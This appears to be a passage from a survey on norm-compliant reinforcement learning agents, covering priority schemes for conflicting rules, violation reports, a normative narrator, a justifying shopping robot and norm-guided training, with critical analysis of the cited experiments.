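The same paper describes a simpler scheme, in which the designer lists the rules in order of priority. The system looks for the largest m for which it can guarantee the first m rules whatever the environment does. In the car example, swerving satisfies A but breaks B, so m = 1, while hitting the pedestrian breaks A, so m = 0. The scheme therefore ranks swerving higher, but it doesn't count any rule listed after the first one broken, so if the car has to break B, signaling doesn't increase m.

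A strict ranking of every norm is also hard to justify when some norms are about equally important. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest grouping norms into priority classes and using weights to compare norms within a class, but their robot used weights alone. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines a *prioritized safety specification*, in which the designer arranges temporal-logic rules in priority levels and gives each rule a weight. The goal is to minimise the penalties for violating the rules.

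The penalty at level k is cₖ(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a), where the sum covers only the rules at that level. If actions are compared lexicographically on c₀, c₁ and so on, no number of violations at a lower level can outweigh one at a higher level. If norm A is alone at the top and B and C share the level below, the car swerves whatever the weights are, but the weights still matter in a choice between breaking B and breaking C.

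Rulebooks go further by letting the designer leave some rules unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars, whose behaviour has to fit the law, ethics and local driving culture (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Each rule is a violation metric, a function that measures how badly a possible outcome violates the rule. A speed rule, for example, could measure how far the car exceeds the limit. The designer supplies these metrics and a *pre-order*, a priority relation that allows rules to be equal in priority or unranked.

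The rulebook gives a pre-order over outcomes rather than a single number to minimise, so the car should choose an outcome that no other available outcome beats. Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. Engineers at a company that operates in several places can therefore start with a few priorities that everyone accepts and add to them later.

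Leaving norms unranked avoids assigning them arbitrary numbers, but it leaves more decisions to the tie-breaker, which in Neufeld's systems is the Q-value. If nobody has decided whether privacy or punctuality matters more, the agent will break whichever norm it can earn more reward by breaking.

When ranked rules measure violations by degree, the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. For example, if the higher rule requires distance from parked cars and the lower one forbids crossing into the oncoming lane, the car would cross the line to gain one more centimetre of clearance. A designer can prevent this by setting a distance beyond which the higher rule counts as fully satisfied.

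### Norms that should never be traded

Many people would object that some norms should never be traded against others, and this objection applies most strongly to weighted sums. With weights of 5, 2 and 2, the car swerves to avoid the pedestrian, because the norms it breaks by swerving have a total weight of only 4. If swerving also breaks a fourth norm of weight 2, the total rises to 6 and the car hits the pedestrian. Giving a larger weight to A, the norm against hitting the pedestrian, only increases the number of minor violations needed to outweigh it. For the vacuum robot, injuring one person has the same total weight as damaging itself 200 times.

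Weighted sums also let an agent trade a serious norm against a minor one by risking the serious violation to avoid the minor one. Suppose the broken glass would disappear by itself after one step. The weighted sum for leaving it would then be 1 + 40,000p, where p is the chance that the person walks in. At p = 0.004 the sum is 161, less than the 200 for damage, so the robot would risk the injury to avoid damage to itself. A lexicographic ordering with injury at the top rules out both kinds of trade, but it makes even a minute risk of injury outweigh every other norm.

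In a deadlock, refusing to act or stopping is itself one of the actions to be scored. This includes the refusal that some objectors would require, where the agent does nothing rather than break such a norm. Pac-Man's stop action had the best score in the deadlock with the standing-still norm. For the vacuum robot, doing nothing about the glass is the worst option when it cannot warn the person, at 5,001 or more against 200. A car that stops dead on a motorway may cause a crash. Handing control to a human operator is also an action, and the car keeps moving until the operator responds.

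An absolute norm can guide the agent only if at least one action complies with it. If every action, including stopping, violates the norm equally, the agent has to choose using its other norms. If two absolute norms conflict, the designer can rank them, but then the lower-ranked one is no longer absolute. If the designer leaves them unranked, which one the agent breaks may depend on its reward.

The objector may still be right that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A designer can build this view into the norms without changing how the agent compares actions. The vacuum robot's norm about injuries treats injuring a person and allowing an injury the same way. The designer could replace it with two norms and rank the one against causing injury higher. The agent would then choose to stop more often, since standing still is more likely to allow an injury than to cause one. It would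 not always choose to stop, because the car that stops on the motorway may cause the crash itself.

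## The violation report and what people learn from it

After an agent breaks a norm, its designers may want to know what situation it was in and whether it had a better option. A *violation report* is a record for that purpose. It covers the state, the norms in force, the possible actions and how each of them fares against the norms. Neufeld and various co-authors have described three designs, which differ in what triggers a report, what it contains and how much computation it adds:

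| Design | Trigger | Contents | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved file (2021) | No available action complies | Time, game state, possible actions | Almost none |
| Reporting module (2024) | The agent chooses an action that violates a norm | State, norms, possible actions, least-violating actions | One run of the theorem prover per available action |
| Normative narrator (2026) | Somebody asks about a state and an action | Facts, duties and violations for each action, with the reasons for preferring one | A solver run per action at every step, plus the explanation |

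### A file for every deadlock

The 2021 supervisor also works as an event recorder. Whenever it finds no compliant action, it saves a timestamped file with the current state of the game. In the 2022 version that Neufeld and colleagues describe, the file lists the possible actions and the positions of Pac-Man and both ghosts, which is enough to reconstruct the deadlock. Producing the file takes almost no extra work, because the supervisor has already worked out its contents to choose the lesser evil.

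Designers can also use a saved state to test a new norm. Neufeld and colleagues did this with the standing-still rule, whose effect would have been hard to see in average scores.

A list of positions does not show which norms applied at the time. If the norms have since changed, a reader needs the old version to understand why no action complied. Neufeld later described a fuller report, which records in formal terms what the agent's surroundings were and which norms were in force when the violation happened. It also lists the possible actions and the least-violating ones.

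### Reports from an agent without a supervisor

Running the supervisor at every step takes time, so Neufeld also trained agents on their violations to let them act without it. But without the supervisor, an agent has no event recorder either, so the 2024 paper proposes a reporting module that reactivates the supervisor only when there is something to report.

During training, the agent stores the number of violations |viol(s, a)| for each action it takes. Later, whenever it chooses an action, it looks up the stored number. If the number is above zero, the module restarts the supervisor for that state only, and the supervisor counts the violations of every available action. The module can also save the theory Th(s, a) for each action so that a reader can rerun the proofs.

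For the merchant under attack, the supervisor would need three runs, and the report would list unloading as the only least-violating action. At about a millisecond per run, as in Pac-Man, the report would take a few milliseconds. Steps that violate nothing would need only the lookup.

The module's trigger covers more cases than the 2021 trigger. The 2021 supervisor allows a non-compliant action only in a deadlock, so that system needs to record only deadlocks. An agent without a supervisor may violate a norm even when it could have complied, and the module would report that too.

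The lookup can miss violations because the stored numbers date from training. If a designer later forbids an action without retraining the agent, the stored number for that action is still zero, so the agent does not report the violation. The agent could instead look up the number in a normative filter, which the designer would rebuild whenever the norms change. Neufeld has not reported a test of the module and writes that it would not solve every problem with the transparency of learned behaviour.

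### The normative narrator

*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a module that filters actions as the supervisor does and can also explain why it allowed one action rather than another. It replaces SPINdle with deolingo, a solver that extends *answer set programming* to obligations and prohibitions. The solver takes a program made of rules and computes an *answer set*, a consistent set of statements that the rules support. A companion program, xclingo, traces each statement back to the rules that produced it.

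As under the 2024 rule, the narrator counts the violations of each available action and forwards only those with the lowest count. Deolingo computes one answer set per action from the facts, the norms and general knowledge about the environment, for example that moving north from cell (0, 0) leads to cell (0, 1).

To make the explanations readable, the designer can attach a sentence to each norm. For example, the norm that the agent must be at a safe place in an emergency might have the sentence "Agent must be at a safe place because of emergency." Xclingo prints these sentences when it traces a conclusion. They are free text, so a careless designer could attach a sentence that does not match the norm.

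Neufeld and van Berkel demonstrated the narrator on a standard test game in which a taxi picks up a passenger at one point and earns a reward for dropping them off at another. In their version, rain can turn into a hurricane. The map also has a shelter and a home, which may be at risk of flooding. The taxi has these norms:

- A hurricane counts as an emergency.
- Being at the shelter counts as being at a safe place, and so does being at home if there is no flood risk.
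- In an emergency, the taxi must be at a safe place. If it is not, it must head toward one.
- With a passenger on board, the taxi must be at the passenger's destination. If it is not, it must head toward it.
- In an emergency, the taxi has permission not to be at the destination.

Both duties to head toward a place are contrary-to-duty obligations. The taxi cannot be at the destination the moment the passenger gets in, so even an ordinary trip starts in deadlock and stays deadlocked for most of the way. A supervisor that saved a file for every deadlock would produce one for nearly every step of a routine drive. The narrator's explanations are easier to manage because it produces one only when asked.

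### West in a hurricane

Neufeld and van Berkel describe a passenger who asks to go east, toward a hotel, during a hurricane. The taxi drives west toward the shelter, and the passenger demands an explanation. For this example they removed the permission, so that both pairs of duties apply in full:

| Duty | West | East | North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | violated | violated | violated |
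| Head toward a safe place | met | violated | violated |
| Be at the destination | violated | violated | violated |
| Head toward the destination | violated | met | met |
| Violations | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The narrator compares only the actions with the lowest count, so any action missing from the table, such as driving south, was either unavailable or had more violations. In Neufeld's earlier systems, the agent would have used Q-values to choose between tied actions, so a taxi that earns its reward by delivering passengers might well have driven east.

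The narrator instead has an optional tie-break. If several actions tie for the lowest count and each violates at least one norm, it compares the *values* that the norms promote. The norms about safe places promote Safety and the norms about the destination promote Duty, which the designer has ranked below Safety. Driving west opposes only Duty, while driving east or north opposes Safety, so the narrator forwards only driving west.

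The sample rule that Neufeld and van Berkel give for this comparison does not quite produce that result. Under the rule, an action opposes Safety if it violates the duty to be at a safe place, and driving west violates that duty too. The example's verdicts make sense only if the comparison uses the duty to *head toward* a safe place, because the three directions differ on that duty.

The taxi would also not need the tie-break if the permission were still in force. The permission cancels the duty to be at the destination, so the duty to head toward it never arises. Driving west would then cause one violation and driving east or north would cause two, so the taxi could choose west by counting violations alone.

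The order of the two steps matters more, because the narrator counts first and compares values only to break a tie. A low count can therefore beat a high value. In the earlier example of the self-driving car, the narrator would return only braking and never reach the comparison in which the pedestrian's safety outranks the road markings.

### Two tiers of explanation

The passenger wants to know why the taxi drove west rather than east. Neufeld and van Berkel call this a *contrastive* question because it compares one action with another. They take the structure of their answer from the philosopher Ralph Johnson, who divides an argument into two tiers.

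The *illative* tier gives the reasons that bear on each action. The narrator sorts them into brute facts, institutional facts (those that follow from constitutive norms) and deontic facts (the duties that apply). For driving west, one brute fact is that the taxi is heading toward safety, one institutional fact is that there is an emergency, and one deontic fact is that the taxi must be at a safe place. The narrator also gives the number of violations, which is three.

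The *dialective* tier deals with the reasons on the other side and why they do not prevail. It begins with a trace of the rules. In the taxi's case, one branch of the trace runs like this:

1. The taxi met its duty to head toward safety, because it was driving toward the shelter.
2. It had this duty because it was not yet at a safe place.
3. It had to be at a safe place because there was an emergency.
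4. There was an emergency because there was a hurricane.

A second branch links the passenger in the taxi to the unmet duty to head toward the destination. The trace is followed by a comparison of values, in which east and north are rejected because they oppose Safety, the higher value.

An engineer could use the trace to find a faulty rule, since every step corresponds to a rule in the program. A passenger may not get much from it, because it is printed as an indented list of fulfilled and unfulfilled obligations, and the passenger mostly needs to know that there is a hurricane and that the shelter is to the west. Neufeld and van Berkel describe the explanations as understandable but did not test them on anyone.

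### What the narrator costs the taxi

They did measure how the narrator changes the taxi's behaviour. They trained the agent for two million steps and then ran 100 episodes with the narrator and without it, with the permission in force. Apart from the deliveries, the figures are average violations per episode:

| | Without narrator | With narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
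| Be at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Head toward a safe place | 6.97 | 0.0 |
| Be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Head toward the destination | 0.39 | 0.0 |

The narrator removed every violation of the two duties to head toward a place, which the taxi can always act on, at least one at a time. Some violations of the duty to be at a safe place were bound to remain, because no taxi can reach a shelter the instant a hurricane starts.

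Deliveries fell from 98 to 55 in 100 episodes, a drop far too large to be due to chance. According to Neufeld and van Berkel, the taxi sometimes waited so long at a safe place that the episode ended before it could pick up or drop off its passenger.

The paper does not explain why violations of the duty to be at the destination more than doubled. Passengers probably spent longer in the taxi, since outside an emergency each step spent away from the destination adds a violation. The total for all four kinds of violation fell 29%, from 20.03 to 14.22 per episode. But this total gives a delayed passenger the same weight as a taxi out in a hurricane, so the separate figures are more informative.

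### Changing the norms after reading the reports

A designer who finds a pattern in the reports can change the norms without retraining the agent, because the supervisor stores them separately from the policy. Neufeld and colleagues did this in their first Pac-Man experiments, where they ran six tests of 100 games each with two trained policies. The "safe" policy cannot tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones and avoids them all, while the "hungry" policy hunts the scared ones.

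| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1193.39 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1211.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian with danger norm | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

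Under the hungry policy, Pac-Man ate 170 ghosts in 100 games without the supervisor and none when the supervisor applied the vegan norms. Its score fell because it lost the points for eating ghosts, but it won no fewer games.

One violation of the vegetarian norms, which protect only blue ghosts, still needed explaining. From the violation reports, Neufeld and colleagues identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, given the information it had. They added a "danger" norm that forbids entering these places when a ghost is near. Moving north counts as entering danger if one of the four places is within reach to the north and a ghost is near that place.

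With the danger norm, the number of blue ghosts eaten per game fell from 0.01 to 0.00, the share of games won fell from 94% to 87%, and the average score fell from 1413.8 to 1336.2. Neufeld and colleagues concluded that the new norm had completely eliminated violations.

The evidence for this is weak, because 0.01 ghosts per game is a single ghost in 100 games. If Pac-Man ate a blue ghost in one game out of every hundred on average, it would still have a 37% chance of eating none in 100 games. It is also uncertain whether the norm made Pac-Man win fewer games, because with 100 games per test, a gap of seven percentage points would come up by chance about one time in eleven.

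In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 games per test and an agent trained on 250 games instead of 100. Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts with or without the danger norm. It won 90.1% of games with the norm and 89.3% without it, and its average score was also slightly higher with the norm. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra training explains why the results differed from the earlier ones. For example, the dead end where a ghost could trap Pac-Man contains no food, so a well-trained agent has little reason to go there.

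These results don't show whether the danger norm prevents any violations, but they suggest that it does little harm. Neufeld and colleagues still think it is useful when a designer wants a guarantee against a rare but bad outcome. They also found it useful to test a poorly trained agent first, because it gets into situations that a better one avoids. The case with the one blue ghost came from such an agent.

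The hungry policy ate no ghosts in 100 games under the vegan norms, but it ate 43 in the larger test of 1,000 games. The reports on these violations were clearer than the report on the one vegetarian case, because almost all of them showed Pac-Man caught between two scared ghosts.

### When a new norm makes things worse

Pac-Man can eat a ghost only after eating a power pellet, so Neufeld and colleagues tried a more drastic remedy for the vegan deadlocks. They classed the cells that hold power pellets as dangerous and forbade Pac-Man to enter them. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games, compared with 90.7% under the plain vegan norms.

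In principle Pac-Man could still win, since it does not have to eat the power pellets. Neufeld and colleagues found two reasons why it usually didn't. The forbidden cells acted like extra walls and created four new places where ghosts could corner it. The supervisor would also let Pac-Man lose there rather than let it eat a power pellet.

The other reason was that the policy had not learned about the new norm, so it kept recommending a move into the forbidden cell, and the supervisor kept withholding that move. Pac-Man then took its second-best action, which was sometimes to stop. If the situation did not change, Pac-Man stayed still until a ghost ate it.

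In a stricter version, Neufeld and colleagues forbade Pac-Man from entering regions of 3 by 4 cells around the power pellets. These regions also contained ordinary food, which Pac-Man must eat to win, so it lost every game, with an average score of −174.95.

The designer would not have learned any of this from a report on the original deadlocks, so revised norms need their own tests. Neufeld and colleagues made all these revisions by hand and call automating them a challenging direction for research. They also doubt that a designer can always write a workable norm against entering a dangerous situation, and would prefer an agent that plans ahead.

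### Norms that refer to earlier violations

The supervisor can use its own record of violations as well. Neufeld and colleagues had it keep a fact for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a blue or an orange ghost. They then wrote two variants of the vegan norms that refer to these facts:

- Under "all-or-nothing", Pac-Man may eat any ghost once it has eaten one.
- Under "switch", Pac-Man may eat more ghosts of the same colour as the one it has eaten.

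In 1,000 games, the all-or-nothing Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts but violated its norms only 55 times, because the later ghosts were permitted. With the switch norms, it ate 68 ghosts and violated them 57 times. Because the number of ghosts eaten no longer matches the number of violations in these variants, Neufeld and colleagues had to count violations separately. They also checked the logs to confirm that no game had more than one violation.

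They noticed that both variants led to more violations than the plain vegan norms, under which Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in total. They think the points for eating permitted ghosts affected learning, so that Pac-Man got into more situations where it could not avoid eating a ghost. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, a norm that relaxes after a violation does give the agent an incentive to break it, because the first violation becomes more rewarding.

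### What the reports cannot explain

A violation report shows how the norms apply to an action, but not necessarily why the agent chose it. Neufeld points out that a trained agent acts on its Q-values, which contain nothing of the original norms except a rough measure of how likely violations are from a given point. When an agent does something that looks wrong, an investigator can run the supervisor on that state and action. If the supervisor finds no violation, either the suspicion was mistaken or the norms are too permissive, in which case the designer has to correct them and retrain the agent. If it finds a violation, the investigator still does not know why the agent learned to choose that action.

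The taxi's explanation is better in this respect. The narrator allowed only one action, so the reasons for allowing west also explain why the taxi drove west. If it had allowed two, the taxi would have used Q-values to choose between them, and the explanation would not cover that choice.

Reports can be especially misleading about an agent that has learned to accept one violation now to avoid more later. One version of the merchant's world has four dangerous areas. The trained merchant enters the second, although it could go round it, because the way round leads through the other two. If the norms count a step toward a dangerous cell as entering danger, as in Neufeld's dissertation, the merchant's step violates a norm while another step complies. The report would list only the compliant step as least-violating, so the merchant's choice would look like a mistake, even though it passes through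 one fewer dangerous area overall.

The three pacifist norms in the 2024 paper would create a different problem. Stepping into a dangerous area violates none of them, because the merchant is not there yet. The violation appears one step later, when every action breaks the rule against being there. The report would show an ordinary deadlock, but not that the merchant had chosen the step that led to it.

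A report on a single state cannot fix this, because the agent's choice depends on what happens later. Neufeld and van Berkel propose that future explanations compare how many violations the agent has learned to expect from each possible course of action.

Violations that the supervisor does not detect produce no report. Neither the 2021 trigger nor the 2024 one would respond to the move in which vegetarian Pac-Man ate a blue ghost on a power pellet. The 2021 paper lists this case among those that the violation reports revealed, but Neufeld later found no record of a violation. The discovery presumably came from other game records, since the game keeps its own count of eaten ghosts, but most agents have no such second source.

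### A robot that justifies its violations

Some researchers have tested explanations of this kind on people. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a robot that goes shopping for somebody who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has enough money for only one of them. It could walk out without paying, but it has a rule against that. Its two rules are:

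- Never leave the store while holding something you have not bought.
- Leave the store while holding everything.

The robot has a separate cost for each rule. The cost of the rule against stealing is the number of objects it steals, and the cost of the other rule is the number it leaves behind. The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so the robot compares plans on that cost first:

| Plan | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
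|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

Buying the glasses and buying the watch tie for best, and the robot buys the glasses. A user can then ask which rules it follows, what it did and which rules it broke. The robot answers the last question by saying that it did not leave the store while holding the watch.

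The user can also ask why. The robot looks for an alternative course of action in which the thing in question does not happen, and compares the costs. There are four kinds of answer:

- The question rests on a false assumption. If a user asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
- There was no alternative. The robot did not buy everything because that was impossible.
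- The alternative was equally good. The robot could have bought the watch instead of the glasses without breaking a more important rule.
- The alternative was worse. The robot could have left with everything, but only by breaking a more important rule.

After the last kind of answer, the user can ask what the robot would have done, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot replies that leaving with glasses it has not bought is worse than leaving without the watch.

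Kasenberg and colleagues had people judge the robot's answers on a test task and compared them with simpler versions. Their version did better on how intelligible the robot was, how well people understood how it works, and how much they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way.

Greater trust is a good result only if the explanations are true. The robot's explanations are true because the costs it cites in its answers are the same ones it minimises when planning. Such explanations would not give the actual reasons of an agent that acts on learned Q-values. The method depends on conditions that a learning agent often lacks: the robot knows exactly what each action will do, nothing happens by chance, and it always carries out a plan with the lowest cost.

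The robot also cannot put every rule into words. It can express a rule that Bob must not injure anybody, but not one that leaves both people unspecified. Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every rule in their logic has a clear English equivalent.

### Changing the norms in conversation

In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), users can change the same shopping robot's norms by talking to it. If a user tells the robot that it must not leave the store, the robot adds that norm. If the user then says that it may leave, the robot removes the norm.

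Adding a norm also changes the robot's account of the past. If, after the shopping trip is over, the user forbids the robot to leave the store, it reports having broken that rule, although the rule did not exist when it left. This can help someone who wants to know how past behaviour would fare under new norms, but it would be a serious error in an audit. Storing the norms in force at the time in the report avoids this error.

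A user can also try out a change before making it. For example, the user can ask what the robot would have done if it didn't have to leave with everything. The robot answers that it would simply have left the store and broken no rules. If the user likes the result, the command "make it so" applies the change. Neufeld and colleagues learned the effects of their stricter Pac-Man norms only by running games with them, and a question of this kind might have shown some of those effects earlier.

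Kasenberg and colleagues demonstrated the system with sample conversations and reported no tests with users. They acknowledge several weaknesses. A new norm automatically takes priority over all older ones, so a casual instruction would outrank the rule against stealing. Users have to state exactly which norm to remove. A malicious user could remove a moral norm, so the researchers suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and making some norms permanent.

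They also suggest that when a user adds a norm, the agent could describe what it would do if the norm had a higher or lower priority, and ask which behavior the user prefers. This would settle some conflicts before the agent has to act on them.

An agent already in deadlock could also ask for help, and the narrator provides part of what it would need. A user can query the narrator at any time about any state and action, including one the agent has not taken yet, so the taxi could show its passenger the case for going west and the case for going east before it turns. Neufeld and van Berkel demonstrated only an explanation after the event. A taxi that asked first would also have to do something while it waited for an answer, and during a hurricane, waiting in the street violates the duty to be at a safe place.

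## Training the agent on its violations

A supervisor that only withholds actions at run time does not change the agent's policy. The agent still plans for reward alone, so it can reach avoidable deadlocks. The self-driving car reached the private road at the end of a one-way street because it had planned its route without considering the norms.

Withholding forbidden actions can also hurt an agent's performance even when it always has a compliant action. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, tested this on a small version of Pac-Man with a 5-by-3 grid, 11 food pellets, one power pellet and one ghost. An agent trained only on the score won 68.5% of its games and averaged 441.71 points. When the supervisor withheld its forbidden moves, the agent ate no ghosts, but it won only 46.6% of its games and averaged 25.22 points, because it had never learned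 to play well within the norms.

### A second reward for compliance

Neufeld's remedy is *norm-guided reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns about violations while it learns its task. The agent keeps its ordinary reward R(s, a) and receives a second one during training:

N(s, a) = −1 if action a does not comply with the norms in state s, and 0 if it does.

The supervisor computes N(s, a) for each action the agent takes, but it does not withhold any actions during training. The agent learns two separate Q-functions, Q(s, a) for the task reward R and C(s, a) for the compliance reward N. It updates C by the same Q-learning rule as Q, with N in place of R.

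Since N is never positive, the highest possible compliance value is 0. An action has this value if the agent can take it and then avoid violations for good. To choose an action, the agent works in two steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest C(s, a).
2. Among these, it takes the one with the highest Q(s, a).

This is a lexicographic ordering with compliance above the task, so no amount of task reward can make up for a worse compliance value. Suppose the car comes to a junction where one turning leads to an unavoidable violation three steps later. With γ = 0.9, that turning has a compliance value of −0.9³ = −0.729. If the other turning leads to no violations, its value is 0, and the car takes it even if the route is longer.

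Neufeld also tried a weighted version, in which the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + wC(s, a). If w is large enough, this also puts compliance first, but the designer has to find a suitable w.

### Why the size of the penalty does not matter

When a designer subtracts a penalty from the task reward, the size of the penalty matters. Pac-Man earns 200 points for eating a ghost, so a penalty of 100 points for doing so would still leave a net gain of 100.

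In the two-step scheme, the agent never compares penalties with points. If the designer changes the penalty from −1 to −50, the expected total of penalties becomes 50 times as large under every policy. The same policy therefore still has the best total, and the same actions still have the highest compliance value. Neufeld proved this for any two negative penalties p and q by showing that every policy's compliance value under p is its value under q multiplied by the positive number p/q.

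The result depends on using the same penalty for every non-compliant action. Separate penalties for each norm could change which policy is best. In the weighted version, the behaviour depends on the product of w and the penalty, so a designer who halves the penalty has to double w to preserve it.

### Training with and without the supervisor

In the small Pac-Man game, Neufeld replaced the vegan norm with a more abstract one, which requires Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games:

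| Training | Supervisor at run time | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Norm-guided | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The two-step and weighted versions learned the same policy, so they share a row. Norm-guided training cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth without harming the agent's play. With the supervisor added, the agent won the most games and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. Neufeld traced this violation to the known accident in which Pac-Man and a ghost meet on a power pellet.

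Without the supervisor, the norm-guided agent still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor, when used, prevented nearly all such violations by withholding moves, so compliant moves were available and deadlock cannot explain the result. The agent had therefore not learned the most compliant policy, even after 9,000 games on a grid of 15 cells.

The full-sized maze has too many states to store a separate value for each one in a table, so Neufeld estimated each Q-function as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of ghosts within one step of Pac-Man. With these estimates, the two-step version failed completely. Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate any norm.

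The weighted version did play. After 300 training games, the agents had these results in 1,000 test games:

| Training | Supervisor at run time | Games won | Ghosts eaten in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | 90.8% | 1,669 |
| Norm-guided | no | 91.9% | 34 |
| Task reward only | yes | 91.1% | 43 |
| Norm-guided | yes | 90.4% | 21 |

Neufeld concludes that norm-guided training works better than the supervisor alone, presumably because the agent learns to avoid places where two scared ghosts can trap it. The gap between 34 and 43 ghosts is small enough to be due to chance. The drop from 43 to 21 is better evidence that training helps, because almost all the violations that remain with the supervisor in place should be deadlocks.

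An agent's features limit which norms it can learn. When Neufeld added a permission to eat blue ghosts, the agent still avoided ghosts of both colours because its features did not distinguish them. With separate features for each colour, it ate blue ghosts freely, but it also ate 20 forbidden orange ones in 1,000 games. An agent trained only on the task, but run under the supervisor, ate no orange ghosts. For these reasons, Neufeld recommends using training and supervision together.

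### The merchant who fights

In a deadlock, N(s, a) is −1 for every action, so the second reward does not distinguish a minor violation from a serious one. In the 2024 paper, Neufeld trained the pacifist merchant this way. The merchant took the intended route, through the dangerous area it could not avoid and around the other, but it fought when bandits attacked.

Unloading violates one norm and fighting violates two, but the penalty is −1 for both. Both actions also end the attack, so the merchant can expect the same penalties afterwards. The two actions therefore have equal compliance values, and the merchant chooses between them by task reward. It fights because fighting lets it keep its goods. The duty to negotiate under attack has no effect on what it learns.

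Neufeld had predicted this problem in 2022 and described another one, in conflicts that a ranking resolves. The scheme gives no penalty in these conflicts, so the parent who speeds to hospital with a dying child is not penalized. This is reasonable if the parent could not have prevented the emergency. But if an agent's own earlier choices led to the conflict, a small penalty would teach it to avoid the situation. Neufeld left how to tell these cases apart for future research.

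A designer could make the penalty larger when an action violates more of the norms. Neufeld decided against this because the designer would again have to choose penalty sizes. In a complex environment, it can be hard to predict how penalties of different sizes will affect behaviour.

### Long-run compliance, then violations, then reward

Neufeld's repair is to leave the penalty at −1 and store the number of violations |viol(s, a)| separately for each action. This *violation counting* needs no extra runs of the theorem prover, since the run that determines the penalty also produces the count. The agent then chooses in three stages:

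1. It keeps the actions with the highest compliance value C(s, a).
2. Among these, it keeps the actions with the fewest violations in the current state.
3. Among these, it takes the one with the highest task value Q(s, a), and chooses at random if several tie.

When the merchant is attacked, fighting and unloading both pass the first stage. Fighting fails the second because it has two violations, so the merchant chooses to unload before it considers the task reward. In Neufeld's experiment, the merchant followed the same route as before and unloaded when attacked.

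Neufeld put long-run compliance first so that the agent can accept a violation now to avoid more later. This is why the merchant on the map with four dangerous areas entered the second area. It also unloaded each time bandits attacked.

This behaviour can conflict with the earlier advice to keep the supervisor at run time. If the norms treat a step toward danger as entering it, the supervisor blocks that step whenever a compliant one is available. It would send the merchant around the second area and into the other two. A designer who wants the agent to accept one violation to avoid more has to let it override the supervisor, which then no longer protects against the avoidable violations that remain after training.

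The merchant experiments show that the method can produce the intended behaviour. Neufeld reports the results as routes on a small map and gives no violation rates over repeated training runs, so the experiments don't show how reliable the method is.

### What the agent minimises

The first stage minimises a quantity that Neufeld calls the *expected non-compliance count*. For a policy π it is

ENCC(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ(1 − compl(sₜ, aₜ))]

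where compl(s, a) is 1 if the action complies and 0 if it does not. Neufeld proved that the three-stage policy has the lowest possible ENCC. The proof is short: the penalty at each step is −(1 − compl(s, a)), so the policy with the highest expected penalties, meaning those closest to zero, also has the lowest ENCC.

The paper describes ENCC as an expected count of violations, but it counts non-compliant steps. A step that violates five norms adds as much as a step that violates one. Suppose the agent can choose between two courses of action, both of which lead to full compliance afterwards. With γ = 0.9, they compare as follows:

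| Course of action | Violations now | Violations at the next step | Discounted non-compliant steps | Discounted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad step | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Two lesser steps | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |

The compliance value is −1 for the one bad step and −1.9 for the two lesser steps, so the agent takes the bad step and commits five violations rather than two. The second stage would have selected the action with one violation, but the first stage had removed it.

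The second stage also does not count violations at later steps. Suppose two routes tie on compliance value and each has one violation at the current step. Even if the next unavoidable violation breaks one norm on one route and five on the other, the agent chooses on task reward alone.

A designer could fix both problems by setting the second reward to −|viol(s, a)|. The agent would then minimise the expected discounted number of violations, by the same proof. Multiplying all the penalties by the same number would still make no difference. The merchant would also unload without the second stage, because the penalty would be 2 for fighting and 1 for unloading. All violations would still count equally, however serious they were.

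Discounting makes later violations count for less, which affects the trade between violations now and later. Take the map with four dangerous areas and treat each crossing as one non-compliant step. Entering the second area now costs 1. If the way round leads through the other two areas after 5 and 10 steps, it costs

0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.59 + 0.35 = 0.94

The merchant would therefore go round and cross one more dangerous area than it needs to. With γ = 0.99, the cost of going round rises to about 1.86, so the merchant would enter the second area instead. A policy with the lowest ENCC can commit more violations than necessary if it commits them late enough.

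### Advisors that argue about the norms

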